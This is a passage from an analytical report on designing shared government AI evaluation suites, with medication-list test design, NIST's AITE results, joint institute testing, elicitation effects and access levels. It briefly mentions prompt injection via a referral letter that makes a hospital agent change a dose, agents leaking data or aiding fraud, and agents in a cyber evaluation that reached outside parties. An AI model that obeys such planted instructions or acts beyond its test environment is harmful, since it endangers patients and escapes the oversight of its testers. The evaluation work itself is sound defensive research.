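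That choice affects how they report the result. Suppose the model makes a serious mistake in 2 per cent of the ordinary cases and 15 per cent of the dangerous ones. The error rate over the whole test is 3.3 per cent, but a hospital should expect only 2.03 per cent in daily use, because dangerous cases are much rarer there than in the test. Hospitals need the 2.03 per cent figure to plan their work and the 15 per cent figure to decide which patients the model should not handle.

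### Harm to a sector and failure within it

"AI risk in health care" can mean that somebody uses a model to attack a hospital, or that the hospital's own model makes a mistake. The same is true of other sectors:

| Sector | Harm to the sector | Failure in using a model there |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | An attacker uses a model to break into patient records | A model lists a weekly medicine as a daily one |
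| Energy | An attacker uses a model to shut down part of a grid | A model misreads a maintenance log, and a worn part stays in service |
| Finance | Criminals use a model to impersonate a bank's customers | A model gives an applicant the wrong reason for refusing a loan |
| Defence | An enemy uses a model to find flaws in a military network | A model takes a civilian lorry for a missile launcher |

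Testers need a version of the model with reduced safeguards to measure the harm it could do to a sector, and the version on sale to measure its failures in use. The cyber and chemical tests in the common core already measure much of this harm, so an energy module should add only what they lack, such as tests on the control equipment found in power stations.

Combining tests of safeguards and clinical usefulness in one score would be misleading, because safeguards can improve one result and worsen the other. For example, a doctor at a poisons centre may need to know how much of a drug is lethal. A model that refuses to answer passes the safeguards test but fails the usefulness test.

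Some cases belong to both columns. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a referral letter that makes the hospital's agent change a dose. Hospitals should test for this themselves, because the outcome depends on what their own product lets the agent change.

### Writing the items and the marking rules

Each of the 200 items contains a family doctor's list, a ward chart and a note of a conversation with the patient. Pharmacists base the items on real cases, altered enough that nobody could identify the patient. They also write the correct list and a rubric.

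The obvious rubric gives a point for each medicine with the right name, dose and frequency. Suppose a patient takes ten medicines, including methotrexate for arthritis, which people take once a week. If the model's letter lists the other nine correctly but says to take methotrexate daily, it scores 90 per cent, even though that error could kill the patient.

The pharmacists therefore add a list of critical errors, any of which fails the whole item, and the testers report the critical-error rate next to the average score. The list has to be short, because if a misspelt brand name counts as critical, almost every letter will fail and the hospitals will learn very little from the rate.

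In 30 of the items, the records conflict and don't show which one is correct, so the right answer is to flag the medicine for a pharmacist to check. The testers also count unnecessary flags, because a model could avoid every error by flagging every medicine, which would save no time.

### Checking that experts agree

Before any model is tested, two pharmacists separately mark the same 200 sample drafts as safe or unsafe. They agree on 176 drafts (88 per cent), calling 164 safe and 12 unsafe. They disagree on the other 24, with each pharmacist calling 12 of those unsafe.

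Most of that agreement comes from the large number of safe drafts. Each pharmacist calls 88 per cent of the drafts safe, so if they had marked at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed 79 per cent of the time (0.88² + 0.12² = 0.789). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is (0.88 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Of the 36 drafts that at least one pharmacist called unsafe, they agreed on only a third.

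The pharmacists then discuss the 24 disagreements. Some arise because the rubric is vague, for instance about whether leaving out a vitamin matters, and a clearer rule settles them. In others, the pharmacists understand the rule but disagree about the patient. The testers should move those items from the main score to a separate set, because a model cannot be right or wrong about a question that competent pharmacists answer differently. After the changes, two new pharmacists mark a fresh sample, since the first two now know each other's views.

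Test builders often report a weaker check, in which experts review finished test questions. Scale AI had evaluators with doctorates review the questions in its DualChem benchmark, according to FedScoop. Reviewers can catch wrong answers, but if they see the answer first, they may accept one they would not have given themselves.

If a second AI model marks the drafts, the testers should compare its marks with the pharmacists' marks on the unsafe drafts in particular. A model that marked every draft safe would agree with either pharmacist 88 per cent of the time, as often as the pharmacists agreed with each other.

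### Comparing scores with results in use

The hospitals can first run the model in the background for a month. It drafts a list for every patient, nobody on the ward sees the drafts, and a pharmacist later compares a sample of them with the letters that were sent. Suppose the critical-error rate was 2 per cent in the test but is 5 per cent in the background run. If most of the extra errors come from scanned handwriting, the module needs items that include it.

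A background run cannot show how people will use the drafts. In the studies of novices in biology, models often scored higher working alone than people did when using them. The hospitals therefore also need a trial in which randomly chosen wards get the drafts and the others carry on as before. An independent pharmacist checks letters from both groups without knowing which is which, and the hospitals record how long each letter took.

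Even a successful trial may not improve the service. David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, gives the example of programmers who write code faster with AI but deliver the digital service no sooner, because the delay was somewhere else (MeriTalk's *GSA CIO Says Telemetry Will be Key to Proving AI’s Long-Term Value*). A hospital might have its letters ready an hour earlier while patients still wait all afternoon for the pharmacy to fill their prescriptions.

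### Stating where the module does not apply

A module's score is exact only for the items in it. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes NIST's guidance on statistics for AI tests, which separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST warns that the two can differ and need different calculations. Users nearly always want the second figure, so the module's developers have to specify which questions count as similar.

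For the hospitals, the statement might read: "These results apply to adults leaving general wards, with records in English and up to 20 medicines. They should not be used for children, cancer treatment or intensive care." Children's doses often depend on body weight, which the test items for adults do not cover. The statement should also name the hospitals that supplied the cases. The AI devices for detecting a collapsed lung were less accurate at a second site with different patients, and a list of medicines from one region may also transfer poorly to another.

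### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

An agency that has good data but no testing staff can now offer the data to NIST. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in summer 2026, and NIST (2026) published a road map for it on 24 July. A data provider supplies a meaningful task and an original dataset that nobody else can access, and a model provider submits a model. NIST runs the model on this blind, or sequestered, data in a closed environment. The data provider learns how well leading models do its task, and the model provider learns how its model compares with others on the same data.

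Anyone who accepts the participation agreement and rules may apply, so the hospital group could offer its discharge letters. NIST tests models in the order they arrive. In the early phases, though, it chooses datasets by how easy they are to add and how useful they would be.

The programme has four phases, with no dates given for any of them. In the first, NIST will accept very few new tests and models while it works out its procedures. It will add more kinds of task in the second phase and accept large numbers of tests and models in the third. The fourth is for long-term growth. NIST wants the programme to eventually cover hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields, with fully automated testing.

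The road map also sets a goal that the finished programme be secure enough to handle controlled unclassified information, the government's category for material that is sensitive but not secret. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, however, says that it will already protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information. A hospital should ask what protection exists today before it sends patient data.

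The first three tests each give a model one or more images with some text and ask for a short answer. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the number of trials, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed the scores of a single model in mid-August 2026. Lower scores are better on all three tests:

| Test | What the model must do | Trials | Score (95% confidence interval) | Score without looking at the images |
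|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Give the probability that an image shows no dot, one dot or two | 641 | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) | 0.22 or less |
| Human genome variant curation | Say whether a list of genetic variants is entirely correct | 10,000 | 0.561 (0.549–0.572) | 0.50 |
| Public safety event recognition | Say whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | 0.069 (0.031–0.104) | 1.00 under the published formula |

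NIST calls the model "Example Model 1" and says only that it is open source and dates from autumn 2025. AITE had therefore produced no comparison of frontier models by then, but the scores show how the tests work.

A quantum dot is a tiny semiconductor structure that can hold single electrons. Researchers tune it by adjusting voltages and reading the resulting diagrams, which takes expertise and a lot of time. According to the test specification from NIST (2026), a physics-based algorithm labelled the diagrams, and four experts independently inspected every labelled diagram.

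The score is the average squared difference between the model's three probabilities and the correct ones. If an image certainly shows one dot, a model that answers one-third for each option scores ((2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²) / 3, or 0.22. The example model did worse, but it may still classify the diagrams better than chance. A model that always claimed to be certain and was right 60 per cent of the time would also do worse, scoring 0.27. A laboratory that wants to automate tuning could perhaps use such an overconfident model by ignoring the stated probabilities and taking only the most likely answer.

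The genome test is the closest of the three to health care. Laboratories read a person's DNA in fragments, line them up against a reference genome and list the differences, called variants. Good reference data helps laboratories check clinical tests. The model receives an image of the DNA data with a list of supposed variants and must say whether the whole list is right. According to the NIST (2026) specification, the answers are based on several sequencing technologies, and experts confirmed them. An expert also spot-checked the new data, but NIST gives no figure for how often experts agree.

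The score is the average of two error rates, the share of faulty lists the model accepts and the share of correct lists it rejects. A model that accepted every list would score 0.50. The example model scored 0.561, which is worse than chance, and with 10,000 trials bad luck is not a plausible explanation. Reversing all its answers would improve the score to 0.439. Testers who see a result like this usually check the transcripts for a misread instruction or a scoring mistake before concluding anything about the model's understanding of genetics.

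NIST chose difficult regions of the genome because most of the sequence contains no variants. This makes the test more informative, but a clinic can't assume it would see the same error rate across a whole genome.

For public safety, annotators watched scripted videos, mostly filmed from a distance, and marked the emergencies. When a video contains an event, the three frames used in the test come from the event's start, middle and end. A dispatcher's system would have to find those moments itself in hours of footage, which is a harder task. The NIST (2026) specification has no entry for agreement between annotators, although the other two specifications have one.

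The scoring formula is also puzzling. It assumes that 1 per cent of clips show an emergency and treats a false alarm as 20 times as bad as a miss, so the false-alarm rate gets 1,980 times the weight of the miss rate. One false alarm in 3,000 trials would add at least 0.66 to the score, so a model that scored 0.069 must have raised none and missed about 7 per cent of the emergencies.

There are other possible explanations. NIST may have reversed the two costs in the document, since most people would rather a dispatcher look at an empty street than miss a fire. Or it may have published the raw cost before the formula's final adjustment. In that case the model raised about ten false alarms, and its score was nearly seven times worse than the 0.01 it would have got by never raising an alarm. A fire service can't tell from the published score which explanation is right. It could if NIST reported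 the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and every sector module should do that even when it also reports a weighted score.

NIST publishes the results of every submitted system, names the organisation that submitted it, and updates its summary reports at least once a year. Buyers can use these results to compare models, but a developer that expects a poor score may choose not to take part. NIST warns against assuming that a model would do as well on new data or tasks, and says that some generalisation may become possible once AITE has many more tasks.

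### GSA, CAISI and the USAi platform

USAi's console lets agencies create and run their own tests, compare models from several companies and track the models' costs, according to FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025). Agencies can also use the USAi team's tests and benchmarks, according to USAi's *Console*. In *AI strategies and compliance plan*, GSA's chief AI officer, Whitman (2025), adds that agencies can view answers side by side and export the data for an audit. A benefits office could load its 200 eligibility questions and have results from several models the same day.

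The office cannot use the console to check whether those questions are good. The memorandum between GSA and CAISI, announced on 18 March 2026, was meant to help with that. CAISI is to help with benchmarks and workflow trials, and to supply tools and advice on method. GSA also promised evaluation guidelines and checklists that other agencies could use for their own missions. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans for methods to test a system before an agency deploys it and tools to measure its performance afterwards. The plan includes hands-on research with federal workers, according to Washington Technology's *GSA, NIST partner to craft evaluation standards for AI tools*. Those workers are the people who could judge whether a benchmark resembles their job.

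Neither agency appears to have published the guidelines, the checklists or any results from the workflow trials, although they may have shared some privately. When the agreement was announced, GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about how it evaluated models at the time, what rubric it would use or whether it would make the assessments public.

More than 20 agencies had USAi by December 2025 and more than 25 by June 2026, with another 16 due by the end of the year, according to Bordoloi (2026), in *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*. MeriTalk's *GSA Begins Charging Agencies for USAi* reports that in September GSA stopped offering the platform free and began charging a platform fee plus the cost of use. GSA now presents testing as part of what agencies pay for, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). An agency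 has good reason to ask which tests GSA ran, on which version of a model, and whether the people who do the work helped write the tests.

USAi's usage records could help compare test scores with real use, because they show which offices use which models and for what kinds of task. But if staff choose model A twice as often as model B, A may be more accurate, or it may just answer faster and sound more confident. GSA could find out by having caseworkers grade a random sample of answers from both.

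### Defence

The need for a module to test people and models together is clearer in defence than in most sectors. FAS's *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Defense Department lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses, and relies too heavily on pilots led by vendors. One of these, a partnership with Scale AI, began in February 2024. The memo is a policy proposal with no test results of its own, but it specifies what a defence module should contain.

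FAS proposes measuring accuracy on particular tasks, such as identifying objects in satellite images, and whether a model keeps to the rules of engagement, which say when forces may use force. The tests would also measure delay when decisions must be made quickly, loss of performance under stress, and resistance to tampering. FAS also calls for simulations for particular regions and commands, since a model that works well with clear images and a good connection may fail when an enemy jams the signal. Under the proposal, the department would require vendors to take part before it awards a contract, and its own specialists would attack the systems using classified knowledge of real threats.

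FAS estimates that all this would cost an extra $10 million on top of an existing testing and research budget of $10 million. The increase would equal CAISI's entire annual budget.

The best evidence in the memo comes from Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to develop software that could fly in air combat with little human help. Expert test pilots could override the software, and often did so too early because they did not trust its unfamiliar tactics.

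An invented example shows how much this can matter. In 100 simulated engagements, the software chooses well 90 times and badly 10 times. The pilots override 30 of its choices, 8 bad and 22 good, and their own choices succeed 70 per cent of the time. Together, the pilots and software succeed in 89 engagements, 68 where the pilots accept a good choice and 21 where they take over. The software alone would have succeeded in 90. If the pilots had overridden only the 8 bad choices, the total would have been about 96.

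Testers would miss the problem if they tested only the software, which would score 90 per cent. If they tested the whole team, they would get 89 per cent and might conclude that the pilots added nothing. To see what happened, they have to record each override and whether the software was right at the time. The remedy is probably to train the pilots or add a display that explains the software's plan, neither of which involves changing the model.

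FAS also wants testing to continue after a system enters service, because performance can decline as conditions change. It says there is no consensus on how often to repeat the tests and asks the department to study the question.

### Testing the model or the finished product

The main argument for testing the model alone is that it takes less time than testing every product. If 25 agencies each have 20 uses for AI, they have 500 products, perhaps built on a dozen models. Testing each product for two weeks would take one person about 20 years, much of it spent finding the same weaknesses. Model tests can also start before any product exists, and they help to locate faults. If a product fails at a task that its model does well, the cause is probably the instructions, the data or the way staff use the product.

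The better model does not always make the better product, because staff catch some kinds of mistake more often than others. Suppose model A makes a serious mistake in 6 per cent of discharge letters and model B in 3 per cent. A's mistakes are obvious, such as a missing dose, and pharmacists catch 80 per cent of them. B's are plausible but wrong doses, and pharmacists catch only half. A buyer who saw only the model scores would choose B, even though 1.5 per cent of its letters would go out with a serious mistake, compared with 1.2 per cent of A's.

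Products built on the same model also differ. According to FedTech, USAi adds no controls beyond those in the underlying models, so each agency decides whether to add its own or rely on the vendor's. One agency might have the model answer only from the agency's rulebook and show the page it used, while another gives staff a chat window without those limits. A single score for the model would be wrong for at least one of these products.

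I think agencies should use model tests to rule out models, and product tests to approve any use that could seriously hurt someone. A health regulator would need product test results before allowing a discharge tool onto hospital wards. An office that uses a model to tidy up meeting notes could rely on the model's test score and check a few notes each month.

Product tests go out of date when the vendor changes the model, and few hospitals could afford to repeat a trial each time. They could instead rerun the 200 module items overnight and have a pharmacist read the new mistakes. If the mistakes are no more common than before and no harder to spot, the old trial is still a reasonable guide. If the model has started to make mistakes that look correct, the hospitals should run a new trial, even if the model's score has gone up.

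### One core result in three sectors

Sectors can share more tests than it might seem. Many jobs involve finding facts in long documents, so the common core could include a test of this under general capability. Such a test might have 400 questions about documents of up to 300 pages, with one correct answer to each question in the text. A model might answer 98 per cent of them correctly.

A single test of a model's accuracy on long documents could serve a hospital that wants summaries of patient records, a bank that checks loan agreements and a power company that searches maintenance manuals. If the model scored 70 per cent, all three could reject it without further testing. They could also use the same breakdown of results by document length. If accuracy fell sharply after 100 pages, each would know to split its documents.

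The 98 per cent means something different to each of them, though. The bank may need to find all 40 obligations in a loan agreement. If the errors are independent, the chance of finding all 40 is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent. Real errors tend to cluster in badly organised documents, so the share of agreements with no errors might be higher than 45 per cent, but it would still be far below 98 per cent.

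In a patient record, a later entry often corrects an earlier one, so the model may find "no known allergies" on page 12 and miss the reaction to penicillin on page 240. Hospital staff also ask questions that the record doesn't answer. The core test has no such questions, so it doesn't penalize a model for inventing an answer instead of saying that it found nothing. Much of the information in the power company's manuals is in diagrams, and a text-only test can't show whether the model reads them correctly.

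Each sector can add perhaps 50 items of its own to the 400 shared ones: whole loan agreements for the bank, contradictory and incomplete records for the hospital, and pages with diagrams for the power company. The three would then need 550 items in total, compared with 1,350 for separate tests of the same size. The bank should report the share of agreements in which the model found every obligation, because an average over single questions would hide a missed obligation.

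## Running the same tests in many agencies

The bank, the hospital and the power company might each want to run the shared questions about long documents themselves. Patient records may have to stay inside the hospital, classified items have to stay on classified computers, and any agency may want to test the version of a model it has bought. Sharing a test saves work only if scores from different sites are comparable.

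In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran the same tests on one openly available model, Llama 3.1 405B. They used public benchmarks that were already easy for leading models. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's first result was 89.9 per cent, against 94.8 in Britain and 96.4 in the United States. Singapore had recorded almost three times as many mistakes as the United States. The teams exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and that they had set different limits on the length of its responses. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

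The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 73.3 for Britain, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the United States. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer tuning detailed instructions, while the other two gave it basic ones. This time there was no mistake to correct. A buyer that required a score of 80 would have accepted the model only on the American result.

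### The settings to fix

Two agencies that want the same result have to agree on at least these settings:

| Setting | What to record | How two sites can drift apart |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact release, the company that serves it, and any compression | Each site uses a different company's copy |
| Prompt | Full text, including worked examples | Only one site asks for step-by-step reasoning |
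| Tools | Each tool, its version, and how much of its output the model sees | The prompt mentions a tool that one site has not installed |
| Randomness | Temperature and any limits on unlikely words | The temperatures match but the other limits do not |
| Computing budget | Tokens per attempt, reasoning effort, and what the software keeps when a conversation gets too long | One site cuts the model off before it reaches an answer |
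| Attempts | Number per item, and the rule for combining them | One site reports the mean, while the other counts any success |
| Scoring | Rubric, and the scoring program or model with its version and prompt | A new scoring model marks more leniently |
| Stopping rule | What ends an attempt, and how that ending counts | One site lets the model give up, while the other tells it to continue |

The model's name alone is not enough, because companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, according to NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the international network's guidance that the benefits office followed in the earlier example. Some companies compress a model to make it cheaper to run, or limit how much text it can handle at once. The guidance also tells testers to record the exact state of the test code, so that someone can later trace a score to the program that produced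 it.

Under NAAIMES, agencies should always score answers the same way, but they have more freedom in how they get the answers. An economic ministry comparing 30 models needs the same prompt and settings for all of them. A security agency wants to know the most a model can do, so it may need to adapt the prompt to each model, since a prompt that suits one may lower another's performance. The two agencies can still share the test items, the rubric and the scoring model.

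### What moved the scores of agents

Agents have more settings than chatbots, and more can go wrong. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the network's second joint test, which still dealt with conversation. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), its purpose was to find out whether results change with the language of the test. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists the other participants as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea.

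The same nine took part in the third exercise, which covered agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. The United States was not among them, although the testers used CAISI's version of one of the benchmarks.

In the cyber part, teams from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 hacking exercises. They started from the same settings (ten attempts per exercise, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a temperature of 0.7) and then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the prompt lowered average success by up to 6 points on the easier benchmark, but the difference was not statistically significant.

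Temperature mattered for only one of the models. On the easier benchmark, raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 made Model E try more than twice as many different actions, but its average score fell by 39 per cent. Model F hardly changed. (The detailed analysis and the closing summary disagree about which model was which.) Seah and colleagues suspect the difference came from two other settings, which stopped Model F from choosing very unlikely words. Two sites could therefore run different tests even if both report a temperature of 1.15.

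The teams also removed tools without changing the prompt, so the models expected tools they no longer had. Both models usually managed without them, and their success rates fell only a little. But on the easier benchmark, removing the tool for running Python programs increased token use 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. An agency that compared only success rates would not notice the missing tool until it was billed for the extra tokens.

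The two models also failed in different ways, so the stopping rule matters. On the harder benchmark, Model E used up its token limit in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts, while Model F often stopped long before reaching its limit. In one attempt, Model E generated a message that it was giving up, failed to call the tool that would have ended the attempt, and repeated the message on the next turn. One site might record that attempt as a refusal, and another as a failure after a full effort.

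A score can be wrong even when every agency uses the same settings. The instructions for one exercise gave the agent the file name "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. Some of those exercises could still be solved another way. Every site that installed the same faulty exercise would get much the same low score, and their agreement would make the score look more reliable than it was.

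The other part of the exercise tested, in nine languages, whether agents would leak private information or help with fraud. Two models marked the agents' behaviour and people checked the marks. On average, the marks differed from people's judgements in about 23 per cent of cases for one model and 28 per cent for the other, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The models' marks were usually more lenient. Some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. People failed them for starting it, but the models sometimes passed them because they had not finished. In Mandarin, both models' marks were stricter than people's, so an agency can't correct the scores by the same amount in every language.

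Some differences between languages had little to do with safety. The Canadian team found that the agents often resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English, probably because they were worse at carrying out any instructions in Farsi. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. Singapore and South Korea have since run a narrower test of whether agents leak data in ordinary use, without an attacker. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) describe it as a follow-up to the joint exercise.

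### Elicitation can matter more than the model

The changes in the joint tests look small compared with a result from September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the organisation's standard test software and 99.9 per cent with software that uses features of the developer's own system. The first run cost about $26,000 and the second about $19,000.

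With the standard software, Astra can carry forward only the notes it saves. The other program also preserves its earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. This better memory helped Astra more than the highest reasoning effort did. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7 per cent with this program even with its reasoning effort set to none.

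OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the improvement to the same two features, although this is a developer's account of its own product. In September many reports mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the earlier model's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard software. TNW admits that it did this too.

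Both of Astra's scores are useful. An economic ministry should use 62.7 when it ranks models from several companies, because the standard software tests them all under the same conditions. A security agency should use 99.9, because an attacker will use whatever works best. A buyer should find out which kind of memory the product has. The common core should require a standard run of every model and a tuned run wherever a safety decision depends on the result. It should also print the name of the test software beside each score.

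The computing budget raises the same problem. The Decoder reports that UK AISI tested models on seven benchmarks at different budgets, and that success rates rose by up to 25 per cent with more computing. It also reports that newer models gained more. A low cap therefore hides some of the progress from one generation to the next, and UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that raising the cap changes how fast frontier models appear to improve.

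In the joint exercise, by contrast, doubling the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million brought almost no extra successes. The models tested there were weaker and seldom made good use of the additional tokens. For recent models, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* concludes that testers need large token budgets to see what the models can do. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI agents' performance, says a raw score is fine if more spending hardly changes it, but otherwise the measure has to account for spending.

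Agencies with different token budgets can still compare results if they record how many tokens each successful attempt used. Seah and colleagues calculated scores for smaller budgets from completed runs by counting only the successes that came within the smaller limit. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts with a limit of 5 million tokens and succeeds four times, after 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 3 million tokens. Its score is 40 per cent at the full limit, 30 per cent at 1 million and 10 per cent at 250,000. The method is less reliable if the software tells the agent its budget, since the agent may then pace itself.

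### What the institutes have agreed

In February 2026 the network listed eight areas of consensus and five open questions. Members agreed that testers should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They also agreed to report each evaluation separately, which is useful when a suite's users need different parts of it.

The open questions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* are closer to the practical problems of a shared suite:

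- whether a test should start from a theory of how a capability leads to harm
- what to leave out when money and time are short
- how much information to share
- how flexible a report template should be
- how to test a finished system and not just the model inside it

Three members had published answers to some of these questions by July, when the members met in Seoul. France's institute proposes starting with the decision the test will inform, then running tests that need few resources to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. Singapore's institute recommends testing finished systems in realistic environments and combining automatic and human scoring. Canada's answer, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, deals with disclosure. Each answer is the view of a single institute, and members did not adopt them as common rules.

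The network also finished its first best-practice document in time for the Seoul meeting. It covers automated tests of models but excludes safeguard testing, unrequested behaviour, uplift studies and the difficulties specific to AI agents. Agencies will therefore have to write their own joint rules for most of the measures in the common core for now. Members plan to cover AI agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

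### A shared architecture

Agencies are more likely to use the same settings if the settings come with the test. In a shared task format, each item contains the question and any files, the tools the model may use, the budget, the stopping rule, the scoring rule, a version number and a sensitivity label. The hospital's 200 discharge letters and the bank's loan agreements would use the same format, so the same program could run both tests.

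Sector modules then become interchangeable. A health department loads the common core with the hospital module, while a bank regulator loads the same core with the finance module. If the hospitals correct a faulty letter, only their module gets a new version. NAAIMES recommends a numbering system that distinguishes changes to a test's design from additions and simple repairs. An agency could see that versions 2.3.1 and 2.3.2 are nearly the same test, but that a score from version 3.0 needs a fresh comparison.

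Test items should be stored separately according to their sensitivity. Anyone can copy the public items. Sensitive items, such as sequestered chemistry questions, stay with the agency that wrote them or with a central tester, and classified items stay on a classified network. Each site installs the same release of the test software and brings in the model to be tested. NIST already does something similar for data owners in its AI Technology Evaluation, though at a single site.

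Software on a classified network is often out of date because each update needs approval. If the NSA is still running version 2.3 when CAISI moves to 2.4, their scores may differ for that reason alone. CAISI should keep the old version available and run a sample of models on both versions until the NSA updates.

The log should hold everything the model received, wrote and did, as well as the scoring model's reasons for each mark, so that agencies can score old runs again when a rule changes. For example, if the pharmacists decide that leaving out a blood thinner is a critical error, the testers can apply the new rule to the letters that 12 models have already drafted and have comparable scores the same day, without paying for new drafts. If they changed the prompt, they would have to run the models again, because the old log doesn't show how a model would have responded to a different prompt.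 Who may read the logs is a separate decision.

Testers also need these logs to look for unrequested behaviour, which pass rates can hide, as UK AISI points out in an article on reading transcripts.

Every site could do two quick checks before each round. It would first score the same stored log as the other sites. If a program does the scoring, the results should match exactly, and any difference points to the scoring. It would then run a small set of public items on an open model whose files it can keep unchanged. If the sites' scores match on the stored log but differ on the new run, the likely causes are the prompt, the tools or the way the site serves the model. Singapore's team could have found its mathematics problem this way in an afternoon.

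### What Inspect settles

Agencies could build most of this architecture on Inspect, the test software that UK AISI released as open source in May 2024. Inspect lets testers set up repeatable multi-step tests, score them, compare models and keep detailed logs. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* names several users, including METR and other government institutions. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, dropped its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect, partly because Inspect already had secure environments for agents.

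A common program removes many accidental differences in how agencies run a test. For the joint cyber test, UK AISI supplied code that translated each model provider's format for messages and tool calls into Inspect's standard format. Three teams could then run the same exercises without each writing its own code to connect to the models.

But Inspect can't fix a badly designed test. Testers still have to choose the prompt, decide how many tokens are enough, and check whether pharmacists would agree with the scoring model. The misnamed file would have caused the same failures in any software. Not every site has to use Inspect. In the first joint test, the institutes used both Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and they resolved their differences by comparing settings and logs.

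Inspect also needs a lot of supporting infrastructure. The Engineering Playbook, which UK AISI published in 2026, divides the work into five layers, and Inspect provides only the first, the framework for the tests. The other layers isolate the tests, control and record calls to model providers, give researchers a place to work, and supply enough computing power to host very large models. A small agency may find it cheaper to send its module to a site that has all five.

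UK AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that agents in one of the institute's own cyber evaluations reached people and organisations outside the test. Every shared site therefore needs isolation strong enough for the most dangerous test it runs, and a written plan specifying who can stop a run and whom they must tell.

### Levels of access to a model

The same test can measure different things depending on which version of the model the testers have and where it runs:

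| Access | What testers can measure | What they still can't measure |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface: the product anyone can use | Job performance, refusals, and how the company treats an ordinary customer | Abilities hidden by refusals |
| Early access: a version supplied before release | The same performance and refusals, in time to influence the release | The final product, if the developer changes it before release |
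| Reduced-safeguard model | The most the model can do | How well the safeguards on the public version work |
| Weights in a government facility: the numbers that make up the model, on government computers | Capability on secret items that the developer never sees, exact repeats years later, and the effect of further training | Filters and monitoring that run on the company's own computers |

An agency often needs access to the public version of a model and a reduced-safeguard version at the same time. If the reduced-safeguard version answers 80 per cent of a set of dangerous chemistry questions correctly and the public version answers 15 per cent, the safeguards are blocking most of the correct answers the model can give.

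In the first three rows, the model usually runs on the developer's computers, so every test item passes through them. The developer can promise not to keep the items, but a tester with sequestered or classified questions may not want to rely on a promise. An agency that holds the weights avoids this problem but has to run the model properly itself. NAAIMES warns that models hosted by testers are particularly likely to run in a degraded state, for instance because of compression or a wrongly formatted prompt. The agency should first reproduce the developer's published score on a public benchmark, because otherwise a low score on the classified test proves very little.

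Anyone can get this fullest form of access to an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4. For American frontier models, the government depends on voluntary agreements. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced three, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers to five, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier, and NIST says the government has renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect CAISI's new instructions.

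The agreements cover testing before release and assessment afterwards, and allow testing in classified environments. NIST does not say how many of the more than 40 evaluations to that date used models with reduced safeguards, or whether any developer has handed over its weights. Both would affect what evaluators can conclude from the results.

Testing after release matters because a product can gain abilities even when its underlying model doesn't change. The changes that UK AISI says should prompt a new test include longer context windows, access to fine-tuning (further training by customers) and new tools such as web search. An agency that can only use the model through a public interface can repeat the core tests after such a change. If the score has jumped, the agency can ask CAISI to examine the new version with fuller access.

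### When neither side can share

A hospital may be unable to send patient records to a developer, and the developer may refuse to send its model to the hospital. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software for computing across organisations without exposing their data. They will use OpenMined's PySyft software to study how to evaluate AI when the data, model or benchmark has to stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The announcement contained no results.

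Testing is easier when only the data is secret. The testers send their program to the hospital, whose staff inspect it, run it on the records and return only the approved results. If the model is secret too, the model and the data have to be run together somewhere that neither owner can look into, such as a sealed part of a computer that releases only the score. Some methods compute on encrypted data, but they are still very slow for large models.

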